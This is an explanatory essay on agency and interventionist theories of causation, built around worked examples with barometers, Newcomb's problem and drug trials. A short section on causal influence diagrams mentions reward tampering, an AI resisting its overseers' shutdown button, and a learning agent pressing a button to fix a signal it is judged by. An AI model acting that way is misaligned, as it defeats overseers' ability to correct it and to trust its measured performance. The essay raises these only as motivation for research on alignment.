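# Agency theories of causation and what it means for an AI to intervene on the world

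## Causes, means and interventions

Manipulability theories of causation explain a cause as something one could change in order to change something else. Damp causes mould, so drying out a house can get rid of mould. A musty smell accompanies mould just as reliably, but masking the smell doesn't remove the mould. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, James Woodward, a philosopher who has his own manipulability theory, notes that statisticians and designers of experiments have long found the idea natural, while most philosophers have not.

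Agency theories hold that A causes B when bringing about A would be an effective means for a free agent to bring about B. Interventionism drops the reference to an agent and holds that X causes Y when some intervention on X would change Y, whether or not any agent could carry it out. An intervention on X is a change to X that can affect Y only through X, and it can be a natural event or a human act.

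Philosophers have raised two main objections to defining causation in terms of manipulation. The definition looks circular, because to manipulate something is to cause it to change. It also seems to exclude causes that nobody can manipulate, such as the moon, which causes the tides. Agency theorists hoped to answer the charge of circularity with a reductive analysis, which defines a concept wholly in terms that do not presuppose it. Interventionists have given up on reduction and argue that their account is still informative.

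The dispute now matters in practice. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people want, use interventionist terms to define several of their central concepts, including agency and incentives.

### From handles to interventions

R. G. Collingwood, a philosopher best known for work on history, published an early modern version of the idea in a 1938 paper and a 1940 book, *An Essay on Metaphysics*. Collingwood thought that the word "cause" had three meanings, which Popa (2016) quotes in full in *Collingwood and Manipulability-based Approaches to Causation*. In history, a cause gives people a motive to act, as when a speech causes a riot. In theoretical science, a cause is a natural event that necessitates another. For doctors and engineers, a cause is something we can produce or prevent, and by doing so produce or prevent its effect.

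Collingwood held that, in the practical sense of "cause", a cause nobody can manipulate is a contradiction in terms, as Strandin (2020) recounts in *Taking Control*. If a medical researcher announced the cause of a disease but no treatment could follow from it, he thought, the profession would denounce the discovery as a sham. On this view, causes even vary from person to person, because people differ in what they can do, and "for a mere spectator there are no causes". Strandin objects that some diseases surely have genetic causes that nobody can treat, and this objection is hard to answer. *On the So-Called Idea of Causation* (Collingwood, 2014), a 1938 paper reprinted in the *International Journal of Epidemiology*, recommends giving up the word "cause" in practical contexts and talking of means and ends instead. In a commentary invited by the journal, *From Handles to Interventions*, Woodward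 (2014) discussed what the paper still has to offer epidemiologists.

Douglas Gasking's "Causation and Recipes" (1955) addresses the narrower problem of telling cause from effect when the two occur together, as when iron gets hot enough to glow. Gasking argued that the heat causes the glow because we have a general recipe for making things hot (put them on a fire), and applying it to iron makes the iron glow, but we have no general recipe for making things glow. He also wanted to allow for causes that people cannot bring about, such as the melting of the polar ice that once raised the seas. He counted these as causes because people can produce events of the same sort, such as the melting of ice in a bucket.

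Strandin puts these conditions into logical notation and finds that they rule out causal chains, which Gasking is unlikely to have wanted. A cause needs a general recipe and an effect must lack one, so no effect can also be a cause. In a better-known objection, Alexander Rosenberg argued in 1973 that "making" iron glow already means causing it to glow. Strandin thinks this can be answered by saying instead that if the recipe for heat is applied to iron, the iron will glow.

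In *Explanation and Understanding* (1971), Georg Henrik von Wright answered the charge that agency theories are circular. He held that to call p a cause of q is to say that I could bring about q if I could do p, and that doing p is not a matter of causing p. If the window stays shut, I have not opened it, so the link between the action and its result is logical. Nobody can make Vesuvius erupt, so von Wright broke the eruption into smaller events whose effects we know from experience, such as a stone falling on a head or a heavy load pressing on a roof. Woodward replies, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *An Early Version of an Agency Theory*, that this works only if the distant case resembles the familiar one in the right respects. When two galaxies attract each other, the relevant resemblance is that the same law of gravity applies, which has nothing to do with anyone's experience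 of acting.

*On The Foundations Of Agency-Manipulability Theories Of Causation* disputes that Collingwood, Gasking and von Wright were forerunners of the later agency theories. It argues that this misreading has led to confusion between what causation is, how we know about it and how we should study it. The objection has some merit. Popa reads Collingwood as classifying kinds of explanation, and Strandin suggests that Gasking's theory makes better sense as an account of how people form causal beliefs. The three may therefore all link causing to doing without sharing a theory of what causation is.

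Later writers wanted a theory, and in 1993 Peter Menzies and Huw Price recast the means-end idea in terms of the probability an effect would have if an agent freely chose the cause. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a mathematics of interventions that does not require an agent. In 2003 Woodward listed the conditions a change must meet to count as an intervention.

### Equations, graphs and the do-operator

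Pearl's basic object is the structural causal model, a set of equations that state how each variable depends on its direct causes and on unmodelled factors. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the definition that much alignment work uses. Each variable inside the model, called an endogenous variable, has a function that fixes its value given the values of its direct causes and of one exogenous variable, which stands for everything the modeller left out. The exogenous variables are independent of one another and are the only source of randomness. The model's graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. No chain of arrows loops back on itself, so one can always work out the values in order, causes before effects.

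Each of these equations represents a mechanism that determines the variable on its left, so unlike an equation in school algebra, it can't be rearranged freely. Pearl assumes that one could disrupt any of these mechanisms without disturbing the others.

That assumption is what gives the operation do(X = x) its meaning. It replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves all other equations as they were. Makhija (2026), in *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator*, has a three-variable example, in which u and v are exogenous:

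A := u  
B := A + v  
C := 2B

Under do(B = 7), the middle line becomes B := 7. C is then 14, and A is still u. In the graph, the same step deletes the arrow from A to B and keeps the arrow from B to C. Makhija gave a computer-checked proof that replacing equations always removes exactly the dependencies that deleting the incoming arrows removes. The graph doesn't show which value B was set to, so it looks the same after do(B = 7) as after do(B = 8).

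Makhija also proves that an outcome depends only on interventions at the outcome itself or at variables upstream of it. Setting B can therefore change C but never A. Gasking tried to derive this asymmetry from recipes, whereas here it comes from the direction of the equations, which the modeller specifies. A milder operation, the soft intervention, replaces a variable's equation with a new equation instead of a constant, so the variable can still respond to its causes, but in a different way.

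### Seeing a low dial and setting one

In a model with three variables, atmospheric pressure is low with probability 0.3, and a barometer shows the pressure exactly. A storm follows with probability 0.8 when the pressure is low and 0.1 when it is not.

Pressure := low with probability 0.3, otherwise normal  
Dial := Pressure  
Storm := yes with probability 0.8 if Pressure is low, 0.1 if it is normal

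With no further information, the probability of a storm is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. Suppose somebody sees that the dial is low. The pressure must then be low, so the probability of a storm rises to 0.8. Updating probabilities on an observed value in this way is called conditioning, and the result is written P(storm | dial low) = 0.8.

If somebody instead takes off the glass and pushes the needle to low, the second equation becomes Dial := low. The equations for pressure and storm stay the same, so the pressure is still low with probability 0.3. P(storm | do(dial low)) is therefore 0.31, the same as if nobody had touched the barometer.

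| | Storm probability on seeing it | Storm probability on setting it |
|---|---|---|
| Dial low | 0.8 | 0.31 |
| Dial normal | 0.1 | 0.31 |
| Pressure low | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Pressure normal | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Pressure is a confounder here, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlated even if neither causes the other. Someone relying only on the observations would conclude that the dial changes the chance of a storm by 0.7, when it actually has no effect. The two columns agree for pressure because nothing in the model affects both pressure and storms.

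*A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) proves, for the simplest case, that observing a variable and setting it can lead to different conclusions. Let U be 1 with probability p, and let X and Y both copy U. If we observe that X = 1, then Y is certain to be 1, but if we set X to 1, the probability that Y = 1 is still p. The two probabilities differ for every p strictly between 0 and 1. The notation makes this easy to forget because the do-expression is written where an observation would normally go. The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explicitly reminds readers that action and observation are fundamentally different.

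A learning system can also make a signal uninformative through its own behaviour. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of a dog that can perceive a barometer but not the pressure itself. The barometer has a button that makes the next reading high. High readings normally go with sunshine, but once the dog presses the button, the press alone determines the reading, so the reading no longer indicates the pressure.

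### Same data, different causes

The barometer model has a twin. Keep the storm equation and swap the other two round:

Dial := low with probability 0.3, otherwise normal  
Pressure := Dial

The second model, in which the dial affects the pressure, gives every combination of dial, pressure and storm the same probability as the original. For example, a low dial, low pressure and a storm still occur together with probability 0.24. But in the second model, setting the dial low makes the pressure low, which raises the probability of a storm to 0.8, whereas in the original it stays at 0.31. Records from an undisturbed barometer could not distinguish the two models even if they covered a lifetime, but moving the needle for a few days would. The second model seems absurd only because we already know how barometers work. *Causality in Bayesian Belief Networks* (2013), originally a 1993 conference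 paper, also uses weather and barometers to show that we cannot tell whether moving the instrument would affect the weather unless we know the direction of the causal relation.

Woodward has another pair, with equations that look more like those of an economist. Filling in numbers for Woodward's letters, let

Y = 2X + U  
Z = X + 3Y + V

where U and V are unmeasured. Substituting the top line into the bottom one gives Z = 7X + W, where W is short for 3U + V. Anyone who can measure only X, Y and Z will find the same correlations whether Z follows the original equation or the rewritten one. But suppose an intervention raises Y by one unit and leaves X alone. By the original equation Z goes up by 3, and by the rewritten one Z stays put, because Y no longer appears in it.

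In this example, W contains U, which also affects Y, so the rewritten system has a hidden common cause of Y and Z. The definition in Everitt and colleagues requires independent exogenous variables and would rule that system out. It would not rule out the reversed barometer, where the unmodelled factors are independent. Assuming that there are no hidden common causes therefore eliminates only some rival models. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a 2022 theorem that, for almost all structural causal models, observational data underdetermine what interventions would do. The missing information has to come from experiments or assumptions.

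### Decisions, utilities and the alignment question

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that marks some variables as an agent's decisions and some as its utilities. Suppose a skipper looks at the barometer and then decides whether to sail. The decision variable has no equation until the skipper adopts a policy, which is a rule for choosing what to do given what the skipper sees. The arrow from the barometer to the decision is an information link, which shows what the skipper knows when deciding. The utility is a number that depends on the decision and on whether a storm comes, and a best policy maximizes its expected value. Once the policy is in place, the diagram is an ordinary structural causal model, and do(X = x) works on it as before. Decision analysts drew influence diagrams to help people decide well, while Everitt and colleagues use them to predict what a machine-learning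 system will do after training for a given objective.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) lists problems that these diagrams might help with, including side effects, reward tampering, and corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by its overseers without resisting or manipulating them. In *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, a series of posts about artificial general intelligence, the Causal Incentives Working Group, which includes Everitt and Carey, argues more broadly that causality underpins agency and incentives.

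Everitt and colleagues assume that the arrows in such diagrams match the causal structure of the environment. If the arrow between barometer and storm were drawn the wrong way round, a machine that holds the dial at normal would count as preventing storms. The expression do(X = x) also leaves open who or what sets X. This hardly matters for a barometer, but it matters a great deal when X is an AI's own choice, or the button that its overseers would press to stop it. And an effect is a difference, so somebody has to choose the course of events from which to measure it. Alignment formalisms describe an AI's effects, incentives and correction in causal terms, which raises the question of what those terms presuppose.

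## The hand-set barometer and the agency theory

When an experimenter pushes a barometer's needle down to "low" by hand, nobody expects a storm, although low readings usually go with storms. In "Causation as a Secondary Quality" (1993), the philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price built a theory of causation on that difference. They say that A causes a distinct event B exactly when bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. Pushing the needle down is not an effective way to bring about a storm, so the low reading does not cause storms.

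### From means to probabilities

Menzies and Price spelled out "effective means" in terms of probability. Imagine an agent who wants B and cares about nothing else, so that B is worth 1 to them and its absence is worth 0. The expected value of choosing A is then simply the probability of B if they choose A, and the expected value of refraining is the probability of B if they refrain. So A is a means to B exactly when

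P_A(B) > P_not-A(B)

Here P_A(B) is an agent probability, the probability B would have if an agent freely chose to bring about A. Menzies and Price added that we assess this probability from the agent's own perspective, supposing that the agent's free act brings about A *ab initio* (from a fresh start).

Other philosophers had already proposed that causes are events that raise the probability of their effects. Barometers are a standard problem for that proposal, since a low reading raises the probability of a storm without causing one. The fresh start is supposed to solve this problem. Normally a low reading follows low pressure. When the experimenter picks "low" on a whim, the reading follows the whim instead, which carries no information about the pressure. The probability of a storm is then 0.31 whichever reading the experimenter picks, so the reading fails the test for being a cause.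 Pressure would pass if someone could choose it.

The do-operator gives the same numbers, but applying it requires a model whose equations already run from cause to effect. Menzies and Price hoped to get the numbers from the agent's point of view alone, which would have given them a reductive analysis of causation.

Menzies and Price took their strategy from theories of colour. On one traditional view, an object is red if it would look red to a normal observer in standard conditions. They thought that causation is related to our experience as agents in much the same way as colour is to our experience as observers. They answered each of the usual objections to agency theories, including those about human-centredness and causes that nobody can manipulate, as a defender of the colour theory would.

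### The experimenter who watches the pressure

Woodward's counterexample, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, changes one detail. This time the experimenter can see the true pressure on another instrument, and freely chooses to set the needle to match. The equations for pressure and storms stay the same, but the reading now depends on a choice:

Choice := Pressure  
Dial := Choice  

Suppose the experimenter does this every day for years. Storms follow on 80% of the days when they set the needle to low and on 10% of the days when they set it to normal. The correlation has returned at full strength, even though the experimenter set every reading by a free act. The needle still has no effect on the weather, which would have been the same if the experimenter had set it the other way on any of those days.

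Woodward notes that the example works on both main views of free will. On one view, a free act is voluntary and uncoerced, and the experimenter's acts are both. Some philosophers instead require that nothing determines a free choice in advance. The example meets this requirement too if the experimenter matches the pressure with a probability of only 0.9 and nothing settles beforehand what they will do. The probability of a storm is then about 0.66 after a low setting and 0.13 after a normal one, so the choice still carries information about the weather even though it is undetermined.

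The obvious fix is to require that the free act be uncorrelated with the pressure. Woodward finds hints of this condition in a 1991 paper by Price, but points out that it has little to do with what people mean by a free action. A coin toss would satisfy the condition, although a coin has no will, while the experimenter who deliberately sets the barometer to match the pressure would not. The revised theory also fails if the act affects the outcome by some other route, as when being given a pill makes patients feel better whatever the pill contains. In *Causation, Intervention and Agency* (2014), a reply to Woodward, Price accepts that an "overly naive" agency theory is liable to get the pill case wrong.

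A better defence against the pressure-watcher is that agent probabilities are assessed from the agent's perspective, and this agent has just read the pressure. Given that the pressure is low, the probability of a storm is 0.8 whether it sets the needle to low or to normal. The probabilities differ, at 0.8 and 0.1, only for someone who reads the log of settings without knowing the pressure.

But this defence relies on the experimenter knowing what guides their hand. Suppose that falling pressure makes them gloomy without their noticing, and that they tend to pick "low" when gloomy. After some years they read their own log and find that storms usually follow their low settings. If they use the log to estimate the probability of a storm given that they choose "low" tomorrow, the estimate will be well above 0.31, and the needle will count as a cause under the theory. To stay at 0.31, they need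 a reason to disregard the log. The natural reason is that the needle doesn't cause storms, but a theory that is supposed to define causation can't rely on that.

### Is "bringing about" already causal?

The better-known complaint is that the definition is circular, because bringing something about is already causing it. Hausman (1997), in *Causation, Agency, and Independence*, counts this among the well-known reasons for rejecting agency theories. Price breaks the objection into two claims. The first is that people must understand agency before they can understand causation, and the second is that they can't understand agency first, because it is itself a causal notion. If both claims were true, nobody could have learned what a cause is.

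One could accept that the definition is circular but deny that this makes it useless. To test whether the needle causes storms, an experimenter has to know that a hand can move the needle, and that whatever moves the hand has no separate connection with the weather. Both are causal facts, but neither settles whether the needle causes storms, so the experimenter can still learn something from the test. Woodward makes this point about interventions, and adds that non-reductive theories can disagree with their rivals about particular cases, which they couldn't do if they were empty. Suppose a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies. A manipulability theory counts the failure as a cause, because watering the plant would have saved it. On a theory in which a cause must transfer energy or momentum to its effect, the failure is not a cause, because the gardener transferred neither to the plant.

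This reply is enough for someone who wants to know what causal claims mean and how one causal claim can support another, but it does not help a reductive analysis. Price recalls that he and Menzies considered conceding that their theory was not reductive, but decided against it.

The reply also leaves open where causal knowledge starts, since every test relies on causal knowledge that someone already has. Gijsbers and de Bruin (2014), in *How agency can solve interventionism's problem of circularity*, propose that it starts with agency. They argue that the causal judgements people reach by thinking about their own actions generally remain true when restated in Woodward's terms, so people can start from these judgements when they apply his theory. They also cite evidence from developmental psychology that children's causal reasoning develops in roughly this order. Their proposal gives agency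 an important role in how people learn about causes but keeps Woodward's definition of a cause.

Menzies and Price themselves replied that people can learn what "bringing about" means from examples, just as a child learns "looks red" without a definition, by seeing red things and noticing what they have in common. They argued that we all know from an early age what it is like to do one thing and thereby achieve another, and that this acquaintance does not depend on already having a causal concept. They therefore accepted that we need to understand agency before causation, but denied that this is impossible.

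Woodward objected that this picture of learning is too simple. People acquire causal concepts partly through innate mechanisms and partly by picking up skills, which need not involve any conscious experience that they could later point to. Price answered that he and Menzies meant "experience" in the sense in which an employer asks for teaching experience, which requires having taught and not just having watched others teach.

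That is a fair answer to Woodward, but there is another difficulty. Menzies and Price describe the experience of acting, wanting a later event, and believing the event to be more probable given the act. The gloomy experimenter could have that experience too. If they wanted rain and trusted their log, pushing the needle down and seeing a storm arrive would feel just like making it rain. This experience may be enough to introduce the idea of bringing something about, but it doesn't reliably separate real cases from coincidental ones.

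Price says that the appeal to examples explains how somebody could come to have the concept of a cause, but would not satisfy a metaphysician who asks what a world must contain for there to be any causation in it. Agency is one kind of causation, so Price compares making causation out of agency to making bricks out of a special kind of brick. Price thinks that Woodward read the 1993 paper as addressing the metaphysician's question, when it was closer to an analysis of a concept.

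In his later work Price prefers to drop the analysis altogether. He describes his project as philosophical anthropology, which tries to explain why creatures in our situation came to talk and think in causal terms. An anthropologist describing how early humans learned to grunt "red" at tomatoes can say that the tomatoes produced a certain visual response in them, even though they had no word for that response. Likewise, a theorist can use causal language to describe what our ancestors did with sticks and stones. Our ancestors had to be agents, but they did not have to think of themselves that way. This time Price rejects the first of the two claims, that people need the concept of agency before they can have the concept of a cause.

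I think this is the most successful of the replies, but it succeeds by answering a different question. It gives a non-circular account of where causal talk comes from and what it is for. Anyone who still wants to know what causation is will feel that Price has skipped the question. He acknowledges that objection and refers readers to his other work for an answer.

### Two stones and a bottle

The simplest rule the agency theory suggests for how people use causal words is that they will agree that A caused B exactly when they think B is more likely if they bring about A than if they don't. This rule fits their usage well for general claims, such as the claim that aspirin relieves headaches, but much less well for single events.

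Suppose Suzy throws a stone at a bottle and the bottle breaks. An onlooker will say that the throw broke it. But the throw is over, so the onlooker can't regard it as something they might choose to bring about. To avoid this problem, we could restate the rule so that it applies to kinds of event. The onlooker would then agree that this throw caused this breakage if both events happened and throwing stones at bottles generally makes them more likely to break.

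Now suppose Billy throws a stone at the same moment, slightly less hard. Suzy's stone gets there first, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle used to be. Billy's throw was of the right kind, so the restated rule counts it as a cause of the breakage, but English speakers would not call it one. Narrowing the kind to throws whose stone goes on to hit a bottle would not solve the problem. If somebody picked up Billy's stone half an hour later and smashed another bottle with it, Billy's throw would belong to the narrower kind, even though it did not break the second bottle. To exclude such cases, we would have to require that the throw cause the impact, which relies on the notion of causation we were trying to explain.

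Another option is to trace the steps from Suzy's throw to her stone's impact, and from the impact to the breakage. Billy's stone never hit the bottle, so his throw doesn't count as a cause. But some causes make their effects less likely. Suppose a golf ball is rolling towards the hole when a squirrel kicks it away, and by a fluke the slope curves it back into the hole. The kick caused the hole-in-one, but someone who wanted a hole-in-one wouldn't arrange for a squirrel to kick the ball.

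The problem also arises for future events. If two machines are about to throw stones at a bottle and we know that the faster one's stone will arrive first, we can already say that this stone will break the bottle. Yet switching off the faster machine would not make the bottle any less likely to break, because the other stone would break it instead.

Most theories of causation have had trouble with examples like these. Moving from causation to causal talk doesn't avoid the trouble, because the rule wrongly predicts what people would say about Suzy, Billy and the squirrel. Woodward's interventionism can handle the bottle example. We hold fixed the fact that Billy's stone never touched the bottle, and ask whether the bottle would then have survived without Suzy's throw.

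### Newcomb's problem and a second circle

The gloomy experimenter did not know whether to treat their own choice as evidence about the weather. Decision theorists have argued for decades about a puzzle with the same structure, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In front of you are a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Earlier, a predictor who is right about 99% of the time put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if they predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if they predicted that you would take both.

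Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given that you make the choice, and so treats the choice as evidence. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, works through the sums:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000  
Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

So you should take one box. Causal decision theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines it, takes the dependence of outcomes on acts to be causal rather than merely evidential. Your choice can't affect money that is already in the box or missing from it. If q is the probability that the opaque box is full, then q is the same whatever you do:

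One box: q × $1,000,000  
Both boxes: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 for every value of q.

The agency theory has to resolve Newcomb's problem because it defines a cause as an effective means and uses decision theory to define an effective means. If agent probabilities are ordinary evidential probabilities, then taking one box today is an effective means of having had the box filled yesterday, so today's choice counts as a cause of yesterday's prediction. To avoid this result, agent probabilities have to agree with causal decision theory. But if we can make them agree only by deriving them from causal facts, the definition of a cause is circular for a second time. Learning "bringing about" from examples doesn't remove this circularity, because the causal information is built into the probabilities.

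Menzies and Price disagreed about whether evidential probabilities are enough. In his Stanford doctoral dissertation, *Newcomb Decision Problems and Causal Decision Theory* (1984), Menzies defended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and treated the problem as a counterexample to evidential decision theory. In the last chapter, he argued against every defence that tries to reconcile evidential and causal decision theory. Price thought that evidential probabilities are enough if one assesses them properly from the standpoint of the person deciding.

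In 1991 Price illustrated this with Coco, who loves chocolate and suffers from migraines. Doctors have discovered that a pre-migraine state causes both the craving for chocolate and the later headache, just as low pressure causes both the low reading and the storm. Chocolate itself doesn't cause migraines, so Coco should obviously eat it. *Egan and Agents* assigns numbers to a similar case. A migraine is worth −100 and chocolate +1, and the probability of the pre-migraine state is 0.9 if Coco eats, 0.2 if Coco abstains, and 0.25 before Coco decides. The state always leads to a migraine, and migraines never occur without it.

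| | Eat the chocolate | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Using the probabilities given each choice | −89 | −20 |
| Using the probability before the choice | −24 | −25 |

Going by the first row, Coco would give up chocolate to avoid a headache that chocolate does not cause. Price replied that the first row uses the wrong evidence. The figure of 0.2 comes from people who didn't eat chocolate, most of whom presumably didn't want any. Coco, however, would be abstaining to avoid the bad news that eating would bring. Coco has no idea how common the pre-migraine state is among people who abstain for that reason, so Coco can't use the correlation to decide. Since chocolate is still enjoyable, evidential decision theory now recommends eating it, without any appeal to causes.

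This resembles what decision theorists call the tickle defence. If the pre-migraine state influences Coco's choice, it must do so through a craving that Coco can feel. Once Coco has noticed the craving, eating the chocolate provides no further evidence of that state. Brian Skyrms, who favoured causal decision theory, wrote in 1980 that the defence "can be pushed very far, but not, I think, far enough". David Lewis, another defender of causal decision theory, accepted that the defence works for fully rational agents who know their own minds, but objected that decision theory should also help the rest of us. His objection applies to the gloomy experimenter, who has no idea that the pressure is affecting their mood.

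*Egan and Agents* objects instead that Price's argument proves too much. The philosopher Andy Egan imagined a man called Paul who is deciding whether to press a button that kills all psychopaths. Paul would like a world without psychopaths, but he is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button, and he very much wants to live. Most people think Paul shouldn't press it. But if he refrains to avoid learning that he is a psychopath, he is in the same position as Coco, and by Price's reasoning he should ignore the connection between pressing the button and being a psychopath. *Egan and Agents* suggests that Price discarded too much. Coco may not know what abstaining for such a reason would indicate, but still knows what eating would indicate, just as Paul still knows what pressing would indicate.

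None of this settles the original puzzle, in which the predictor is supposed to be reliable however carefully you examine your motives. In the 2011 paper, Price proposes a test for telling the two kinds of case apart. Suppose a random device decides who takes one box and who takes both. If the predictor is something like a clairvoyant, the people assigned to one box will still end up rich. But if a random device decided who smokes, it would not affect who carries a gene that predisposes people to both smoking and cancer. Price wants an agent to use the probabilities that would hold if the device made the choice. The gloomy experimenter would then use 0.31, because a needle set at random has no correlation with storms.

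Price recommends taking one box where the correlation would survive the random device, as in the clairvoyant version. He is willing to say that the choice causes the earlier prediction. On this view, causal and evidential decision theory agree, because we were wrong about what causes what. Price allows that others may prefer to keep the ordinary meaning of "cause", but he thinks they should then admit that causal decision theory gives bad advice in such cases.

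In *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, Price and Liu (2018) ask whether it is rational to do A for the sake of B because A causes B, or whether A counts as a cause of B because doing A for the sake of B is rational. They argue that the first view makes it mysterious why causation should always be a good guide to action. On the second view, causal decision theory is "read backwards", as a statement of what we mean by a cause. They add in a footnote that anyone who takes the second view can't begin by defining rationality in causal terms, because that would be circular.

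So Price can escape the second circle, but only by accepting that choices could in principle cause earlier events. He also has to explain why agents are entitled to treat their own choices as though a random device had made them. He considers one possible explanation, that free agents simply see themselves this way. He had earlier attributed a similar idea to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, that we treat free actions as probabilistically independent of everything except their effects. Since that formula contains the word "effects", Price suggested reading it in reverse, so that an action's effects are whatever still depends on it in the context of deliberation.

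Menzies's position is harder to defend. He thought it rational to take both boxes, and he thought evidential reasoning doesn't reliably lead to that answer. To keep the definition reductive, he therefore needed agent probabilities that came from neither evidence nor causal knowledge. In the 1993 paper, they come from the free act, but the experimenter who watched the pressure was also acting freely.

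## The drug trial and the definition of an intervention

A doctor tests a drug on patients with an illness from which 30% of people recover unaided. For each patient the doctor tosses a coin, gives the drug if it lands heads, and makes no secret of who is getting it. Half of the patients who get the drug recover, against 30% of the rest. Yet the drug is useless. Patients who know that a doctor is treating them become more hopeful, and it is the hope that helps:

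Drug := yes if the coin lands heads, otherwise no  
Hope := yes if the coin lands heads, otherwise no  
Recovery := yes with probability 0.5 if Hope is yes, 0.3 if it is no

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward uses a case like this against the agency theory. The doctor acts freely, P_A(B) is 0.5 and P_not-A(B) is 0.3, so the theory counts the drug as a cause of recovery. Price dealt with the barometer case by using the probabilities that would hold if a random device made the agent's choice. Here a coin did make the choice, and the two probabilities still differ. Tossing a coin makes the two groups alike, on average, before treatment, but it can't ensure that the drug is the only difference between them afterwards.

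Medical researchers deal with this by adding a placebo group, whose members get identical pills with no drug in them. These patients are just as hopeful, and half of them recover too.

| | Takes the drug | Doesn't take the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks they are getting treatment | 0.5 (open treatment) | 0.5 (placebo) |
| Thinks they are not | 0.3 (drug hidden in food) | 0.3 (no treatment) |

Along either row, the drug makes no difference. The open trial compared opposite corners of the table.

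### Four conditions

In his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, Woodward replaced the free act with a change that meets four conditions, which Baumgartner, in *Interdefining Causation and Intervention*, quotes in full. Let X be the variable that changes, Y its possible effect, and I whatever changes X (in the trial, the coin toss, which settles what the doctor does). I is an intervention variable for X with respect to Y when:

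1. I causes X.
2. At some of its values I acts as a switch, so that X depends on I alone and no longer on its other causes.
3. Every causal route from I to Y goes through X.
4. I is statistically independent of any cause of Y that lies on a route that does not go through X.

If patients threw their pills away, the coin would not cause anyone to take the drug, and the trial would fail the first condition. If patients in the untreated group bought the drug for themselves, the coin would not act as a switch. A doctor who gave the drug to the strongest-looking patients would break the fourth condition, because the choice would be correlated with the patients' earlier health. The experimenter who set the barometer to match the pressure made the same mistake.

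The open trial violates the third condition, because the coin also affects recovery by raising hope, and that route bypasses the drug. It also violates the fourth, since the coin is correlated with hope, but only because of the same route. If every patient gets a pill and nobody knows which pills contain the drug, the coin no longer affects hope, and the trial meets all four conditions.

A cause can work by two routes that cancel out. Suppose another drug raises the chance of recovery by 0.2 by killing bacteria, and lowers it by 0.2 by ruining patients' sleep. A well-run trial would find no difference, and in one sense the drug has no effect on recovery. To detect the benefit from killing bacteria, researchers would have to hold sleep fixed with a separate intervention, perhaps a sedative, and vary the drug again. Woodward distinguishes a total cause, which makes a difference overall, from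 a contributing cause, which makes a difference along some route when everything off that route is held fixed.

### Pearl's version

Pearl's do(X = x) makes no mention of I. It sets the value of X "while keeping all other mechanisms undisturbed".

Woodward worries that "all other mechanisms" includes any mechanism that leads from X to Y. To check that a way of giving the drug is an intervention, the doctor would have to check that it leaves the mechanism from drug to recovery intact, but the trial is meant to find out whether any such mechanism exists. Woodward's conditions leave that mechanism out. The drawback is that an intervention on X is always relative to a particular Y. Giving the drug openly is an intervention with respect to the amount of drug in a patient's blood, which hope doesn't affect, but not with respect to recovery.

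Pearl and Woodward also measure effects differently. Pearl calls the whole distribution of Y under do(X = x) the causal effect of X. If half the patients are hopeful, the probability of recovery under do(drug taken) is 0.4, due entirely to hope and the illness's natural course. Woodward prefers to define the effect as a difference between two settings of X. The probability under do(drug not taken) is also 0.4, so the effect by his definition is zero.

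Whether Pearl's definition is objectionably circular depends on what it is for. Baumgartner puts Pearl among the theorists who treat causation as primitive and define interventions in terms of it. Such theorists don't need to define "cause". Woodward defines each notion in terms of the other, so circularity is a more serious objection to his account.

### What the experimenter already has to know

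All four conditions are causal. Even the one about statistical independence is, because it applies only to causes of Y. Woodward remarks that critics who call manipulability theories circular have, if anything, understated their case. They noticed that an intervention has to cause a change in X, but it also has to meet several other causal conditions. A definition of causation based on interventions therefore can't be reductive.

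His defence is the same as for the barometer test. None of the conditions refers to whether X causes Y, so a doctor can check them without knowing whether the drug works. Woodward adds that people learn about causes from experiments, which would be hard to explain if they had to know an experiment's result before they could tell they had done it.

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) describes an experiment that really is circular. Omar has measured two correlated quantities, A and B, and knows that they have no hidden common cause. Sofia is sure that A causes B. She predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, A will keep varying around 0 as before. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia tells him that he must have intervened on A as well. He tries something else, after which B is 5 and A varies as it did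 originally, and Sofia says that she was right.

Sofia accepts an action as an intervention on B only if it leaves A's distribution unchanged, so her prediction would have come true even if B caused A. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under this kind of definition, every model that fits the observational data also passes every experimental test. They also prove that four plausible requirements for matching actions to interventions together produce this circularity, so at least one must be dropped. They suggest that scientists avoid it in practice because experimental protocols and background knowledge restrict what counts as carrying out a given intervention. They think the problem is timely partly because language models now propose experiments for human scientists to carry out and report back on.

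Woodward's conditions would block Sofia's manoeuvre. She could not dismiss Omar's first attempt to set B to 5 just because A changed. She would need a reason to think his action affected A by a route that bypassed B. That reason would itself be causal knowledge, and she would need a source for it.

### The regress

Baumgartner states this problem most fully. For the coin to be an intervention variable, it must cause patients to take the drug. By Woodward's definition of a cause, some possible intervention on the coin would then change who takes the drug. Whatever carried out that intervention would have to cause the coin to land one way or the other, so some possible intervention on that cause would change how the coin lands, and so on without end.

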